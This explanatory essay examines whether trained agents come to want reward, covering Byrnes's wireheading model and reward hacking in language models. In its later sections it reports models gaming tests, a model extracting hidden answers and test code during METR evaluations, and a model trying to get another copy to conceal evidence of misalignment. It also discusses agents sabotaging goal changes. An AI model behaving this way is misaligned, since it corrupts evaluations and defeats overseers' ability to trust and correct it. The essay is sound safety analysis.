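In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes argues that even an agent that plans ahead generally won't be trying to maximise its reward signal. Such an agent seems more likely to aim at reward because its designers build it to choose plans with high predicted reward. Byrnes describes it as a planner that acts on its desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon compares how much the planner desired something with the reward that followed. If the planner gave an event 10 points of desire and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the desire to reduce the difference. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses simple rules, such as changing the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

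This system has an error signal, which is close to a reward prediction error, but only the demon works to reduce it. The planner might want sweets, friendship or a finished job, and it can know that something would be very rewarding without wanting it. Byrnes has elsewhere given the example of cocaine, which he has never tried. He believes it would give him intense feelings, but he feels indifferent about taking it, because reading about a reward doesn't edit desires the way receiving one does.

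The planner could still come to want the reward signal itself if it knew about the signal and the learning process gave the idea of the signal some of the credit for rewards. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, which leaves no other desires. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. One reason is that the first idea to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. Once a child has learned that sweets are rewarding, there is no prediction error left to correct, so learning later about the brain's reward signals doesn't make those signals attractive. Byrnes relates this to blocking, in which a rat that already expects sucrose after a tone learns little about a light presented with the tone.

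A simple calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose each kind of treat brings a reward of 10, and the demon adds desire equally to every idea the agent has in mind until the amounts total 10.

| What the agent learns | Desire for each treat | Desire for the reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| One treat, and only later that there is a reward signal | 10 | 0 |
| One treat, while thinking about the signal from the start | 5 | 5 |
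| Nine treats, while thinking about the signal from the start | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, every lesson about a treat also strengthens the desire for the signal, so that desire becomes as strong as the desires for all nine treats combined. That agent would choose the signal without a treat over a treat without the signal, which makes it a "reward optimizer" by Turner's definition. Turner raised the possibility that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task. A language model that already knows about rewards and trains on thousands of tasks looks more like the last row than the first. But the calculation assumes that the agent thinks about the signal in every lesson, and Byrnes notes that credit may go mainly to ideas that come slightly before the reward.

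Byrnes also offers an explanation for the rats that ran to a salty lever as soon as their bodies lacked sodium. In a more elaborate version of his model, the demon trains a set of separate predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to salt, and older parts of the brain set how desirable salt is at that moment. The rats' desire for salt could then change at once, with no new reward to learn from. In this version, the reward depends partly on the animal's own predictions, so it is no longer a purely external standard.

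One difficulty with Byrnes's model is that the planner resists wireheading only while the demon has mismatches left to correct. If the demon corrected them all, including those in situations where the agent had tampered with its reward, the planner would end up wanting to tamper. Byrnes accepts this and concludes that designers shouldn't want the planner's desires to match the reward perfectly. Critics also doubt that human desires all come from reward. The fear of death is hard to explain that way, because people have it without having experienced death.

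An agent that doesn't want reward may also interfere with the signal, to stop it from changing what the agent does want. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A planner that understood the demon could similarly object to having its goals changed, and Byrnes expects that by default it would try to sabotage the demon. Someone who saw a robot seize its reward button couldn't tell from that alone whether the robot wanted rewards or wanted to prevent them.

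### Reward hacking in language models

Developers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to score well. The term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model that should write a sorting program might instead store the right output for each test, which exploits a weakness in how the developers specified the task. Or it might change the program that computes its reward, which is wireheading. Most reported cases are of the first kind, but the boundary isn't always clear. If a model has to make a program run faster and alters the clock that times it, the clock could count as part of the task or part of the reward.

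Learning to exploit tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In experiments described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models showed more misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend, from about when they began to hack their rewards in training. Models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. Other differences between the training runs may explain some of this correlation.

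The researchers also trained models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable. These models' misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. If the reward alone determined what a model came to pursue, the wording of the prompt shouldn't have mattered so much. The result fits Turner's view better, since the reward could have strengthened a tendency to follow the prompt when it presented hacking as acceptable, and a tendency to break rules when it didn't.

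The researchers also tried a different method, training a model on artificial documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more often than the original model did, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and it described its own hacks more favourably. But the training didn't protect it from becoming misaligned. A model's statements about its reward can therefore be a poor guide to how the reward will change it.

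Hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

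METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Other evidence suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure probably reflects cheating more than ability.

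METR also judged that agents involved in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated to understand how their evaluation scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### What behaviour can show about motives

Testing a finished model normally doesn't change its weights, so the models that METR observed cheating had no training reward to gain. They might still have been pursuing a high score for its own sake, or they might have been repeating methods that had worked in training. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may depend on how a model interprets what the instructions allow.

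Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart by changing the situation. Suppose a model writing a program has found a way to pass the tests without doing the work.

| What drives the model | If it believes nobody will score the program | If it can edit its recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting a high score | It has no reason to exploit the tests | It edits the score |
| Habits that worked in training | It may exploit the tests anyway | It edits the score only if this resembles an old habit |
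| Wanting a program that works | It does the work | It leaves the score alone |

Turner has proposed a demanding version of the second test. A system would count as a reward optimiser if, on many kinds of task, it chose a higher reward signal over finishing its task more than 70 per cent of the time, and if it tried to influence the signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples. He cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually trained a model towards rewriting its own reward function, but the model very rarely did so. This suggests that the model did not strongly desire the signal, though a model might also leave its reward function alone because it expects someone to notice.

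Tests like these work only if the model believes what the researchers tell it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that the developers had caught such behaviour, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection.

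Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't settle whether they pursue reward for its own sake. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be doing so. It may instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about machines that pursue rewards, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Evidence from inside a model could help. Researchers would first need to find activity that tracks how much reward the model expects, even when its success at the task stays the same. Otherwise, the activity might only represent success. They would then need to change that activity and see whether the model's choices change. If the model chose an exploit when the activity predicted a high score, and did the task properly otherwise, that would be good evidence that it was acting for the score.

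Finding that a model represents failure would be much weaker evidence that it wants to avoid failure. A model could use such a representation to correct a sum, to predict that a student will get the sum wrong, or to hide the mistake from a checker, and only some of these uses would involve wanting to avoid failure. Models may not even learn to recognise their mistakes through reward training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reports that reward training didn't reshape the representations of arithmetic errors it studied.
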